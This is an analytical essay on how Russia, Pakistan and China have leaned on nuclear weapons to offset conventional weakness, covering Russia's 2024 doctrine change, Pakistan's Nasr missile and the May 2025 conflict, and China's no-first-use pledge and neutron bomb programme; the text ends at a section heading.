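Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and failed to win quickly. *Russia's Nuclear-Capable Missiles* (Alberque 2024) reported after two years of war that the army had suffered enormous losses of troops and equipment, and that Russia's conventional missiles were less effective than it had hoped. The air force lost so many Su-34 fighter-bombers that the fleet stayed at about its pre-war size even after factories raised production to more than 30 a year.

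Russia also used up missiles faster than it had planned. In November 2022 Ukraine's defence minister claimed that Russia had only 13% of its Iskanders and 37% of its Kalibrs left. He had reason to exaggerate, and Russia kept firing both for years. But Russia also fired old cruise missiles with their nuclear warheads removed and bought ballistic missiles from North Korea. It had run short of the weapons on which non-nuclear deterrence depended in a war against a country much weaker than NATO.

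The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, published a report by Alberque that BusinessLIVE covered in January 2024. He concluded that the war had reduced Russia's confidence in its conventional forces and made non-strategic nuclear weapons more important to it for deterring or defeating NATO. His evidence was mostly the debate among Russian military experts, some of whom wanted to threaten nuclear strikes in Europe. These experts don't decide policy, and Putin was then still resisting calls to change the doctrine. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency reached a compatible view in 2025, when it judged that Russia wanted to avoid a direct conflict with NATO because it thought it could not win one with conventional forces.

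Putin changed the published policy in November 2024. The 2020 version had kept the 2010 condition that Russia could answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons only if the attack endangered the state's existence. Russia now reserves the right to use them against conventional aggression that creates "a critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It may also use them once it has reliable data that aircraft, missiles or drones launched in a massive attack have crossed its border. As before, the policy also allows nuclear use in response to attacks on sites whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear retaliation. It treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear one as a joint attack by both, a description meant for Ukraine and its backers.

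Russia's conventional forces had weakened and its declared nuclear threshold had fallen, as Ven Bruusgaard's explanation predicts. Minic had expected Russia to lower its threshold, partly to compensate for its weakened army and economy. But he also thinks Russia wanted to restore the credibility of its threats over Ukraine, and USIP's *Russia's Nuclear Doctrine Amendments* interprets the amendments mainly as a way to widen Russia's options for coercion. A government that wanted to frighten the West out of arming Ukraine would have written much the same document even with a strong army. Kristensen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the armed forces changed their actual plans.

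The war also made limited nuclear use harder to plan. Kaushal and Dolzikova argue that the success of Western air defences in Ukraine will have strengthened Russian doubts about whether a strike with one or a few missiles would get through. If Russia fired more missiles to be sure, NATO might mistake a warning strike for the start of an all-out attack. Russia may therefore value its non-strategic weapons more while finding it harder to use them in small numbers.

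### Nuclear weapons for Belarus

In June 2022 Putin promised to give Belarus, Russia's closest ally, Iskander launchers and to help it adapt its Su-25 aircraft to carry nuclear bombs. The launchers arrived that December, and Russia began training Belarusian pilots the following April. In December 2023 the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, said that Russia had finished delivering the warheads, and a year later he said there were "dozens" of them.

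Satellite images neither confirm nor refute Lukashenko's claim. They show that since 2023 workers have rebuilt a Soviet-era nuclear depot at Asipovichy with four layers of fencing, air defences and a railway line. Russia would most likely move warheads by rail, and the line was still unfinished in March 2026. Kristensen and colleagues found no conclusive public evidence that any warheads had arrived. Russia has also sent Belarus the Oreshnik, a new missile with a longer range that can carry nuclear warheads. Its likely base is a former airfield in eastern Belarus.

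These weapons add little to what Russia could already do. Alberque told VOA that Russia's air-, ground- and sea-launched missiles could already threaten all of NATO. Their value is mostly political. They tie Belarus more closely to Russia and remind its neighbours of the nuclear threat. Lukashenko says he also asked for nuclear warheads for his rocket artillery and that Putin refused. Alberque takes this as a sign that Russia does not plan to fight at close range with nuclear weapons the way NATO once planned to with the Davy Crockett.

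### What the threats achieved

Putin made his first threat on the day of the invasion, when he warned anyone who interfered of "consequences that you have never faced in your history". Three days later he ordered the nuclear forces onto a "special regime of combat readiness". Russian diplomats later explained that this had meant extra staff at command centres. In September 2022, as Ukraine was retaking territory, Russia made new threats and then quickly toned them down, according to CISAC's *How credible is Russia's evolving nuclear doctrine?*

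The clearest apparent success of Russia's nuclear threats is that no NATO country sent its army to fight. Alberque calls the threats "very successful" in this respect. They may not be the only reason, since President Joe Biden had ruled out sending American troops in December 2021, before the invasion, and NATO had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine. Russia's arsenal would have made Western leaders cautious even if Putin had said nothing. It is still plausible that nuclear weapons kept NATO out, because any direct war with Russia carried some risk of a nuclear one.

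The effect on arms deliveries was smaller. Aleksandr Golts, a Russian military analyst, describes a pattern in his part of the report with Alberque. Whenever Western leaders discussed sending long-range artillery, modern tanks, air defences or missiles, Russia announced a "red line" and hinted at nuclear use. The West held long consultations and then sent the weapons anyway, often too late to have the expected effect. *The Implications of Russia's New Nuclear Doctrine* (Schneider, 2025) cites a former American ambassador to NATO who also concluded that the threats had intimidated Washington. Some of the delay had other causes, such as limited stocks and training time, and nobody has measured how much was due to fear.

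Each Western arms delivery that passed without a nuclear response made the next threat less believable. Minic writes that Russian military experts were calling for changes as early as 2022, and he describes their criticism under the heading "The red lines reddened with shame". From 2023 Russia began to back its threats with actions. It suspended its participation in New START, announced the deployment of nuclear weapons to Belarus and, in the summer of 2024, held an exercise with non-strategic nuclear weapons. In November 2024 it fired an Oreshnik missile with a conventional payload at Ukraine, but Western aid continued.

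The threats had even less effect on Ukraine itself. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed the border and occupied part of Russia's Kursk region for months. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with drones in Operation Spiderweb. Satellite images showed seven destroyed Tu-95 bombers, which belong to Russia's strategic nuclear forces, and four shorter-range Tu-22M3s. Russia could have claimed that the attack met its condition about attacks on nuclear forces, but it did not respond with nuclear weapons. It had little reason to, because most of its strategic warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, and its ability to retaliate was never in doubt.

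The earlier calculation helps to explain this record. Ukraine was fighting for its survival, so only a very high risk of nuclear use would have stopped it. NATO's members had much less to gain from joining the war, so a small risk was enough to keep their troops out. Russia would not risk a nuclear war to stop a shipment of tanks or to avenge a few bombers. Arbatov had warned in 2000 that nuclear threats would not deter an enemy who did damage in small steps. He was thinking of NATO's air force, but his warning also held for Ukraine, which had no nuclear weapons and attacked with drones.

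In July 2026 Dmitry Kuzyakin, the chief designer at a Russian drone company, wrote in the newspaper Izvestia that drones had reduced the "sacredness of the nuclear sword" to zero, according to Lenta.ru's *В России признали обнуление «сакральности ядерного меча»* (2026). In his view, having nuclear weapons used to be almost enough to rule out an attack by a non-nuclear state. He gave an American example, asking whether a country should use nuclear weapons against a regional power whose drones had driven the country's strongest fleet out of the Persian Gulf.

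Kuzyakin, who makes drones, exaggerates how safe nuclear states used to be. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Drones have lowered the cost of such attacks and extended their reach. A country without a strong air force can now repeatedly hit bases deep inside a nuclear power.

### The arsenal in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Putin had offered to keep to these limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump instead called for a new and better treaty. On 11 February, Russia said it would observe the limits as long as the Americans did. The US State Department believes Russia had probably gone slightly over the warhead limit by the end of 2025.

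Without New START, Russia could increase its deployed strategic warheads by up to 60% by loading stored ones, according to Kristensen and colleagues. Loading the bombers would take hours or days, the submarines months and the land-based missiles several years. The extra warheads would do little to make up for weaker conventional forces, because Russia already has enough strategic warheads to destroy any opponent. New START never covered the non-strategic weapons that Russia describes as its offset to NATO. Its end removes the last formal limit on the US and Russian arsenals and will make outsiders less sure of Russia's numbers, although Russia had already stopped sharing data on its forces after September 2022.

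Russia's new strategic weapons have arrived slowly. The Sarmat, a heavy long-range missile due in 2018, failed several tests before its second successful flight in May 2026. In November, Shoaib (2026) reported in *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service* that the IISS had found signs in satellite images from June that crews had loaded a Sarmat into a silo in Siberia.

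On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they announced no arms control talks and did not mention the war in Ukraine. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would bind nobody. A week later a Russian diplomat accused NATO of bringing the world closer to nuclear war.

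The next day, 27 November, Deputy Defence Minister Pavel Fradkov described a large military construction programme. *Russia Prioritizing Nuclear Weapons Infrastructure as NATO Tensions Spike* (Lemon, 2026) reports that he put facilities for new weapons and the nuclear deterrent forces first among its priorities. The programme also includes airfields, naval bases and training grounds. Satellite images in *Aerial Photos Show Russia Rapidly Expanding Military Sites Near NATO Border* (Cole, 2026) show conventional bases growing at five sites between the Leningrad region and the Arctic, including a new garrison near Finland that may hold 6,000 troops. If Ven Bruusgaard is right, Russia should narrow its conditions for nuclear use again once its conventional forces have recovered. As of early December 2026, the broader conditions of 2024 were still in force.

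## Pakistan's battlefield nuclear weapons

### The balance with India

Unlike NATO in the 1950s, which was richer than its rival and chose not to match the Soviet army, Pakistan is far poorer than India and could not match the Indian army if it tried. In 2024 India spent about $86 billion on its armed forces and Pakistan about $10 billion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). India has roughly 1.4 million active troops and Pakistan about 660,000, but India has to keep many of its troops near China, so the gap on the Pakistani front is smaller. In 2015 General Khalid Kidwai, who had run Pakistan's nuclear planning staff for more than a decade, spoke of "a healthy balance between the conventional forces on either side". In *Searching for Method in the Madness* (2015), Nayyar and Mian reply that such a balance would make it hard to justify using nuclear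 weapons on the battlefield.

Pakistan also has little room to retreat. It has about a quarter of India's land area, and its second-largest city, Lahore, is only about 25 kilometres from the border. In 1971 an Indian invasion helped East Pakistan break away and become Bangladesh. The following January, President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gathered Pakistan's scientists at Multan. According to one participant, he repeatedly asked how they could help against India's "overwhelming conventional weapons superiority". Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India held tests.

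Pakistan has always refused to promise no first use. It has never published a doctrine either, because officials think that an enemy could exploit a known threshold, according to Tasleem (2016), in *Pakistan’s Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The best-known account of its thresholds comes from two Italian physicists who interviewed Kidwai and published a report in January 2002. They wrote that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only if its existence as a state was at stake, and listed four ways in which this might happen:

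- India conquers a large part of Pakistan's territory.
- India destroys a large part of Pakistan's army or air force.
- India strangles Pakistan's economy.
- India destabilises Pakistan politically or creates large-scale internal subversion.

Nobody outside Pakistan knows how much territory counts as a large part, or how much economic pressure counts as strangling. Still, an Indian attack that took a little land and soon stopped would probably not have crossed any of these thresholds.

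### Cold Start

In December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament, and India blamed militant groups based in Pakistan. India ordered its army to the border, but its three main attacking formations were stationed deep inside the country and took about three weeks to arrive. By then Pakistan had deployed its own troops and the United States was pressing both sides to hold back. India kept its army at the border for months without attacking.

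Cold Start was an idea for attacking Pakistan faster. Sankaran's *The Enduring Power of Bad Ideas* traces it to a conference of Indian army commanders in April 2004, where a senior officer reportedly described replacing the three big formations with eight smaller "integrated battle groups". These would be stationed near the border and attack soon after a terrorist incident, before Pakistan or outside governments could react. They would seize narrow strips of land, which India would return in exchange for the extradition of militants. The plan assumed that Pakistan would not start a nuclear war over such small losses. According to Ahmed's *Pakistan's Tactical Nuclear Weapons and Their Impact on Stability* (2016), the battle groups were to advance up to 50 kilometres, about twice the distance from the border to Lahore.

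Sankaran doubts that Cold Start was ever Indian policy. He finds that later writing about it relied on two articles from May 2004 that were partly guesswork. The army doctrine that India published that October did not mention it. The air force refused to tie its aircraft to small ground operations. In 2010 the army chief said, "There is nothing called 'Cold Start.'" The army also did not buy equipment for such a plan. It had about 3,900 tanks in 2003 and 4,000 in 2014, while its infantry fighting vehicles fell from 1,600 to 1,445.

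This evidence is strong for the decade it covers, but part of it is now out of date. In January 2017 India's new army chief, General Bipin Rawat, acknowledged that the Cold Start doctrine existed, and in July 2025 the army announced that it was forming new all-arms brigades for the border. India has still never carried out a Cold Start attack. Pakistani planners prepared for one without waiting to see whether it would come, much as NATO had once planned against 175 Soviet divisions without asking how many could fight.

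### Nasr and full spectrum deterrence

On 19 April 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, also called Hatf-9, a short-range ballistic missile launched from tubes on a truck. The army first gave its range as 60 kilometres and later as 70. Kidwai said Pakistan had developed such weapons because people in India were "finding space for conventional war, despite Pakistan['s] nuclear weapons". He expected a Cold Start attack to involve eight or nine brigades, or 32,000 to 36,000 troops, within two to four days.

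Officials call the resulting policy full spectrum deterrence. In a 2023 speech quoted in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), Kidwai said Pakistan has strategic, operational and tactical nuclear weapons with ranges "from zero meters to 2750 kilometers". It can therefore choose to target Indian cities, Indian nuclear forces or troops on the battlefield. Adil Sultan, then an officer on the planning staff, compared this to NATO's flexible response. *Nuclear Emulation* (Tasleem and Dalton, 2019) describes a view in Pakistan that any Indian advance is a threat that can be countered only with nuclear weapons. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the study also argued that Pakistan had partly copied NATO's strategy without necessarily understanding how it would work.

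Pakistan does not say how many of its warheads are for the Nasr. Kristensen and colleagues estimate its whole stockpile at about 170, roughly a tenth the number of Russia's non-strategic warheads.

Some analysts doubt that a nuclear warhead fits inside the Nasr missile, which is only 30 to 35 centimetres wide. Nayyar and Mian cite an estimate that such a slim warhead might need twice the usual four or five kilograms of plutonium. Pakistan had roughly 580 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium at the beginning of 2024. At eight to ten kilograms each, that would make 58 to 72 Nasr warheads, with nothing left for other plutonium weapons. The Nasr was also not strictly necessary. Sankaran calculates that Pakistan could fire its older Abdali missile almost straight up, at about 80 degrees, to land 60 kilometres away. He adds that a 15-kiloton warhead exploding at 523 metres would produce strong blast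 over the same area as a 5-kiloton one at 310 metres.

### How many weapons it would take to stop a tank force

The physicists A. H. Nayyar and Zia Mian calculated what one nuclear explosion would do to advancing tanks. They assumed an explosion 400 metres above the ground and tanks 100 metres apart. The blast would destroy only tanks fairly close to the explosion. Radiation would reach crews farther away, while the heat would neither destroy the tanks nor kill their crews.

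The second and third columns of the table give their results. The last two columns extend these results to an attack by 1,000 tanks, about what eight armoured brigades might bring, on the assumption that the attack stops when half the tanks are lost. The first number in each pair is for tanks 100 metres apart, and the second is for tanks 300 metres apart, when each explosion hits only a ninth as many.

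| Yield (kilotons) | Tanks destroyed by blast | Tanks disabled by radiation | Weapons needed, counting blast only | Weapons needed, counting radiation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 64 | 360 | 8 or 71 | 2 or 13 |
| 10 | 48 | 290 | 11 or 94 | 2 or 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 190 | 16 or 141 | 3 or 24 |
| 1 | 10 | 110 | 50 or 450 | 5 or 41 |

The answer depends mostly on how far apart the tanks are and on whether sick crews stop fighting. Soldiers with a fatal dose of radiation can remain active for hours or days unless the dose is very high, so the number probably lies between the two columns. The figures also assume that every missile arrives and hits the middle of a large group, and that the areas they damage don't overlap. Nayyar and Mian think the Nasr's yield may be anything from a fraction of a kiloton to a few kilotons. With weapons that small, stopping a well-dispersed force by blast alone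 would take more warheads than Pakistan has.

Other estimates are similar. In *Pakistan's Nuclear Sabre-rattling*, Kanwal (2020), a retired Indian brigadier, expected one weapon of 8 to 10 kilotons to destroy or damage 10 to 12 vehicles in a group of 50 to 55. CAPS (2023), an Indian research centre, quotes a Pakistani strategist who called the effect of low-yield weapons on Indian tanks "limited to the extent of being inconsequential".

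The weapons would probably explode inside Pakistan, because their purpose is to stop an invasion. The border region is densely populated, and Sankaran warns in *Pakistan's Battlefield Nuclear Policy* that civilian casualties could reach the tens of thousands. Evacuation would lower the number, but Cold Start was meant to leave no time for it. NATO's war games had also shown that defending West Germany with nuclear weapons would kill large numbers of its civilians.

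### The reply that Nasr is for deterrence

Pakistani officials answer that these calculations are irrelevant because they built the Nasr to prevent a war, not win one. On this view, the missile can deter India as long as Indian leaders believe that an invasion might lead to nuclear use. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who worked on Pakistan's nuclear policy, says the government expects the missile to create "tactical uncertainty, strategic hesitation and international resolve to prevent nuclear war". This is close to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". One explosion could serve as a warning and bring in foreign mediators even if it destroyed very few tanks.

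The argument is sound, within limits. In the earlier calculation, even a 1% risk of nuclear use deters an attacker with little to gain. India would gain little from taking a strip of farmland, so the Nasr does not have to be a good weapon to deter it.

It is less clear when Pakistan would fire. The British analyst Ben Barry had argued that money spent on the Nasr would be better spent on conventional forces. An article on the website South Asian Voices replied that Pakistan was paying for both, and that the missile was a weapon of last resort. It said five defensive army corps would meet an Indian attack first, and Pakistan would turn to nuclear weapons only to prevent the loss of territory or the defeat of its army. But a shallow Indian attack might stop before the army was close to defeat. If the Nasr is a last resort, it does little to close the gap that Cold Start was meant to exploit.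 The Indian analyst Nayan (2025) argues that if Pakistan fires early, it starts a nuclear war over a small loss, but if it waits until its conventional forces are gone, its leaders will struggle to name any military purpose that firing would still serve.

India has tried to deter even a single battlefield nuclear strike. Its 2003 doctrine promises "massive" nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack on Indian forces anywhere, including inside Pakistan. This threat has the same weakness as Dulles's massive retaliation, since an Indian government might not destroy Pakistani cities, and risk its own, over the loss of a few dozen tanks. Kidwai replied that Pakistan's "counter-massive retaliation" could be at least as severe. According to Hoodbhoy and Mian (2016), Pakistan's army has rehearsed using nuclear weapons on the battlefield, and India's has rehearsed fighting on after such an attack and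 then escalating.

### Launchers near the front

A missile with a range of 60 or 70 kilometres has to be close to the fighting. Its launcher is easy to tell apart from other trucks, may not be able to leave the road, and would be an obvious target for Indian aircraft. Arms Control Wonk (2012) pointed out that such weapons are most useful in the positions where they are most exposed to attack and where command is most likely to break down.

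A Pakistani writer in The Express Tribune replied that India would never find the launchers, since more than 2,000 American sorties and missile strikes in 1991 had failed to destroy Iraq's mobile Scuds. This is a fair warning against Indian overconfidence, but Iraq could hide its Scuds across a large desert, while a Nasr has to operate in a fairly narrow strip near the front.

Officials say Pakistan will not station the missiles near the border in peacetime or let field commanders decide when to fire them. The National Command Authority, a committee of civilian and military leaders chaired by the prime minister, would make that decision. A former head of Pakistan's missile programme said in 2013 that Pakistan stored each warhead in three or four parts at different places and would assemble it only "at the eleventh hour". These precautions make theft and accidents less likely, but they also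 make the Nasr slow to use, a drawback for a weapon meant to stop a surprise attack within two to four days.

Several Pakistani experts therefore expect the controls to loosen in a war. The political scientist Zafar Nawaz Jaspal wants field commanders to have the authority to fire, so that the threat is believable. Khan expects them to get that authority and considers battlefield nuclear weapons "extremely destabilizing". Naeem Salik, another former official, thinks Pakistan did not need them, because its existing arsenal had proved effective in 2002 and 2008.

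Sankaran uses the 1965 war to show how battlefield nuclear weapons might turn a local defeat into a nuclear war. Pakistan lost heavily at Kasur, near Lahore, but won at Sialkot the next day and brought the war to a standstill. If a commander at Kasur had had a Nasr battery, he might have fired it.

Keeping the decision in the capital has risks too. Two days after the attack on Mumbai began in November 2008, a man pretending to be India's foreign minister phoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. The army and air force went to their highest alert before American diplomats found that the call was a hoax. A Pakistani investigation traced it to a convicted terrorist with a mobile phone in a Pakistani prison.

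### Narang's test of nuclear postures

Vipin Narang, an American political scientist, has tested whether policies like Pakistan's prevent conventional attacks. In a 2013 article, *What Does It Take to Deter?*, he divided the postures of smaller nuclear powers into three kinds:

- A catalytic posture uses the threat of going nuclear to make a powerful friend step in.
- Assured retaliation relies on an arsenal that can survive an attack and answers only nuclear use. India and China have this posture.
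- Asymmetric escalation threatens early nuclear use against a conventional attack. Narang puts France in this group, and Pakistan since 1998.

He then used a standard dataset of military disputes between pairs of states to compare how often, and how violently, other countries started disputes with states that had each posture. He adjusted for other influences on conflict, such as relative power. Only asymmetric escalation was associated with clearly fewer conventional attacks. Merely having nuclear weapons, or being able to retaliate with them, seemed to make little difference.

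This is the best statistical support for nuclear compensation, but it rests on very few countries. Much of the useful evidence comes from Pakistan and covers only a few years after 1998, because France had no hostile neighbours after 1945 and enjoyed American protection. Governments also choose their postures, so a comparison cannot fully separate the effect of a posture from the reasons for choosing it. In a separate study of South Asia, Narang found that Pakistan's threat of early nuclear use discouraged India from retaliating for terrorist attacks, which made it safer for militants based in Pakistan to carry them out.

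The record up to 2015 fits his finding. India did not cross into Pakistan in 2002, or after the 2008 Mumbai attack, which killed more than 160 people. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh is believed to have worried in 2008 that even selective strikes would escalate into a war that could turn nuclear. But Pakistan did not have the Nasr in either crisis, so any nuclear deterrence came from the rest of its arsenal. India began to strike across the border only after the Nasr appeared.

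### The strikes of 2016 and 2019

In September 2016 militants killed 19 Indian soldiers at Uri in Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim. Eleven days later India said that its special forces had crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and attacked militant camps. Pakistan denied that the raid had happened, which spared it from having to respond. That month its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, had said that Pakistan "will not hesitate to use" its tactical weapons "if anyone steps on our soil".

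India went further in February 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 members of its security forces at Pulwama. Indian aircraft bombed a site near Balakot, outside Kashmir, in the first air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory since 1971. The bombs seem to have done little damage. The next day Pakistan sent its own aircraft, shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot, whom it soon returned. It also convened the National Command Authority, and an official told India, "I hope you know what the [National Command Authority] means". Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, later wrote that the two countries had come "close" to a nuclear war. This is the most alarming account by a senior official, but it appeared in a memoir, and other officials have been more cautious.

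After 2016, Pakistan's policy was to answer each Indian attack with a somewhat harder one, which it called "quid pro quo plus". Dawn's *27 years after Chagai* (2025) concluded from three Indian operations in nine years that the threat of harder retaliation was not deterring India enough.

### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India began Operation Sindoor with missile and air strikes on nine sites that it linked to militant groups. Some of the sites were in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province and home to much of its army. Pakistan said the strikes had hit mosques. Its air force shot down several Indian aircraft within the first hour, and India later admitted losses without giving a number.

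India then sent drones against Pakistani air defences, and by 10 May it was firing missiles at air bases. *Pakistan Army Rocket Force Command Signals A Doctrinal Shift* (2026), published by the Indian army think tank CLAWS, lists Nur Khan, near Islamabad, and Bholari, near Karachi, among the targets. Pakistani repair contracts later confirmed damage at Nur Khan, Shahbaz and Masroor, and on the runway at Sargodha. Pakistan retaliated on 10 May, attacking Indian military bases with missiles, drones and artillery. The two armies agreed a ceasefire that afternoon, with American help, after about 88 hours of fighting. *Stability under Pressure* (Akhtar, 2026) puts the death toll at almost 70.

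Both governments said little about nuclear weapons. Pakistan had test-fired a nuclear-capable ballistic missile on 3 May, before the fighting began. On 10 May the prime minister was reported to have called a meeting of the National Command Authority. The defence minister first played this down and then said no meeting had happened. Even so, the report may have worked like one of Narang's catalytic signals, giving Washington a reason to hurry. American diplomats were already involved by then, so nobody can tell how much difference the report made.

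The greatest danger may have been accidental. Analysts had previously thought that the F-16s at Sargodha had a nuclear role, and the nearby Kirana Hills contain tunnels that may be used to handle warheads or missiles. Local videos seemed to show an explosion in the hills. India's air force denied aiming at the site and said it did not know what was there. Tasleem (2026) argues in *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* that any Pakistani missile launch might have made India think a nuclear attack had begun, so the arsenal limited Pakistan's choices as well as India's.

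Pakistan had prepared for a tank invasion, but India attacked from the air. The Nasr had no armoured column to stop, and it could not have hit Indian aircraft or missile batteries far behind the border. Both governments knew that a larger nuclear strike in response to damaged runways would have been suicidal. Arbatov had predicted in 2000 that nuclear threats would fail in this way against selective air strikes on Russia.

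On 12 May India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced that India would respond to terrorism on its own terms, would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and would make no distinction between terrorists and the governments that support them. If India keeps to this policy, its next response may begin at the level of force this one had reached by its end.

### The Army Rocket Force Command

On 13 August 2025 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced a new Army Rocket Force Command. It will operate conventional ballistic and cruise missiles that can hit targets far behind the front, according to Dawn's *New ‘rocket force’ to bolster strike capability*. The News' *A rocket force* (2025) describes it as a headquarters with several artillery divisions and their supply units, alongside the existing commands for nuclear missiles. Its main weapons are the Fatah missiles. Pakistan tested a new cruise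 missile in that series, the Fatah-IV, in May 2026.

Indian and Pakistani writers explain the new command differently. Chawla (2026), an Indian analyst, links it to the damage India's air force did to Pakistan's air defences. Yousaf (2025), drawing on conversations with officials, reports in *Pakistan's new deterrence equation* that the command grew out of a long development in conventional doctrine. Both explanations can be true, since the army already had Fatah missiles in 2025 and the war gave it a reason to want many more.

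The command is meant to give Pakistan a military option between protesting and threatening nuclear war. That only works if India can tell its conventional missiles from nuclear ones. The force's commander, Lieutenant General Nauman Zakaria, calls it "a strictly conventional force" with its own chain of command, and Akhtar thinks the separation will reduce the danger of escalation. But a separate headquarters doesn't help an Indian radar operator identify the warhead on an incoming missile. Pakistan's nuclear forces also have missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, and Ahmed has suggested that Pakistan might deploy some Nasr batteries with conventional warheads to confuse India.

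### The argument in Pakistan

A year after the war, Pakistani specialists argued openly about what had happened to full spectrum deterrence. Tasleem, who teaches at a university in Islamabad, calls it a "huge but false" promise that nuclear weapons would prevent aggression at every level. She noticed that the government filled Islamabad with pictures of conventional weapons for the war's anniversary in May 2026, but hardly marked the anniversary of the nuclear tests later that month. She puts this down partly to politics, because the army gets more credit for a battle than for a bomb that scientists built and a civilian government tested.

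Dawn's *Reimagining deterrence, 28 years after Chagai* (2026) took a milder view. It said nuclear weapons had worked "only in a limited sense", preventing a full-scale war but not four days of missile and drone attacks. It suggested that parts of the doctrine reflected the threats of the mid-2000s, and wanted strong conventional forces as the first line of defence. Akhtar agrees about conventional forces but still considers full spectrum deterrence useful because, in her view, it prevented a general war, as it was designed to do.

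Zahir Kazmi, an adviser to the nuclear planning staff, rejected the criticism within weeks. In *Chaghai, Marka-e-Haq and Deterrence by Design*, he insists that deterrence "worked fully" and that the lack of nuclear threats does not show that deterrence was absent. He welcomes the rocket force as one layer of the same system, but warns that talk of a partial failure could tempt India to try again. Kazmi also writes that Pakistan never described the Nasr as a tactical nuclear weapon, although Kidwai and a foreign secretary had used that term in 2015.

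These writers agree on most of the facts but disagree about what Pakistan had promised. If the aim was to prevent an invasion, nothing in the record contradicts Kazmi, although no one can know whether India would have invaded without the Nasr. But Kidwai had promised more. He said in 2015 that tactical weapons had "blocked the avenues for serious military operations by the other side", and strikes on air bases near Islamabad and Karachi are serious military operations. A planning staff official quoted by CLAWS was blunter, saying that "if force is employed, deterrence by definition has failed".

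Pakistan is now a test of Ven Bruusgaard's claim that states rely less on nuclear threats as their conventional forces improve. Zamir Akram, another adviser to the planning staff, says that the greater room to fight a conventional war has "raised the nuclear threshold", but Kazmi denies that the nuclear part of the strategy has become less important. Pakistan has not withdrawn the Nasr or promised not to use nuclear weapons first. SIPRI estimates that Pakistan had about 170 warheads in both January 2024 and January 2026, while India's total rose from 172 to 190.

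## China, a weaker nuclear power that kept to no first use

### The pledge of 1964

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. In its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, "at any time and under any circumstances". It said it wanted the bomb to break the monopoly of the existing nuclear powers and to protect itself from American nuclear threats. It also repeated its leader Mao Zedong's saying that the atom bomb is a paper tiger, and argued that people, not weapons, decide the outcome of a war.

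China was then weaker than the United States in every kind of force, and the Soviet Union soon became a second enemy. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their common border in 1969, and by the early 1980s the Soviet Union had 54 divisions there. China kept a small arsenal for retaliation and did not threaten to use nuclear weapons first against a Soviet invasion, which suggests that inferiority alone does not make states rely on them. Medeiros and Fravel found in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010) that for more than three decades China did not build enough forces to overcome its vulnerability to a first strike by either superpower.

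In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 800 nuclear warheads by 1994, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). In 2020 the Pentagon still put the number in the low 200s.

China's no-first-use pledge gave its enemies one less reason to destroy its small, vulnerable arsenal in a preemptive strike. Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told ChinaTalk that the pledge may also have made the Chinese bomb look like less of a challenge to both superpowers.

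### The neutron bomb

China developed one weapon that seemed to contradict its no-first-use pledge, the neutron bomb. This small nuclear weapon produces less blast and more radiation than an ordinary one, so it can kill tank crews while doing less damage to buildings. The United States wanted it to stop a Soviet tank attack in Europe. Ray (2015), in *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"*, reconstructed the Chinese programme from memoirs, technical articles and declassified American intelligence.

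General Zhang Aiping, who ran China's strategic weapons programmes, published a poem in the *People's Daily* in September 1977, three months after the American plans became public. It included the line "Neutron bombs are not difficult", and Chinese research on them began at about the same time. In 1980 he told a visiting American physicist that China would retreat southward from a Soviet invasion and use its cities as strongholds. He said China needed to "bowl neutron bombs over the Soviet border".

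Some of the scientists objected to building a neutron bomb. China already had a few short-range nuclear missiles covering the invasion routes through Mongolia and Xinjiang, where there were hardly any cities to spare from blast. The bomb also competed for staff with a more urgent project, making warheads small enough for long-range missiles. The scientists eased the staffing conflict by working on the physics that both projects needed. They ran five related tests between 1982 and 1984 and successfully tested a neutron bomb design on 29 September 1988.

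Ray found no evidence that China ever deployed the weapon. By 1988 the reasons for having it had mostly disappeared. The Soviet army was stuck in Afghanistan, and China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, expected 10 to 15 years of peace and had cut the army by a million people. Zhang had retired from his main posts in 1985. The final test went ahead largely because the scientists feared that a treaty would soon ban nuclear testing. That year one of them, Liu Huaqiu, argued that the bomb contradicted no first use, used too much plutonium and tritium, and was less cost-effective than precision-guided conventional weapons. He still wanted China to master the design and keep it as a "technology reserve".

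China's no-first-use pledge did not stop it from working on the neutron bomb for a decade. Its interest was strongest when the Soviet threat was greatest, as the common explanation predicts. But Chinese planners expected the Soviet Union to use nuclear weapons early in a war, so they could have seen the neutron bomb as a means of retaliation. Prestige also mattered. Deng had told the weapons scientists in 1966 that China must do whatever others had done.

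### Strategic substitution

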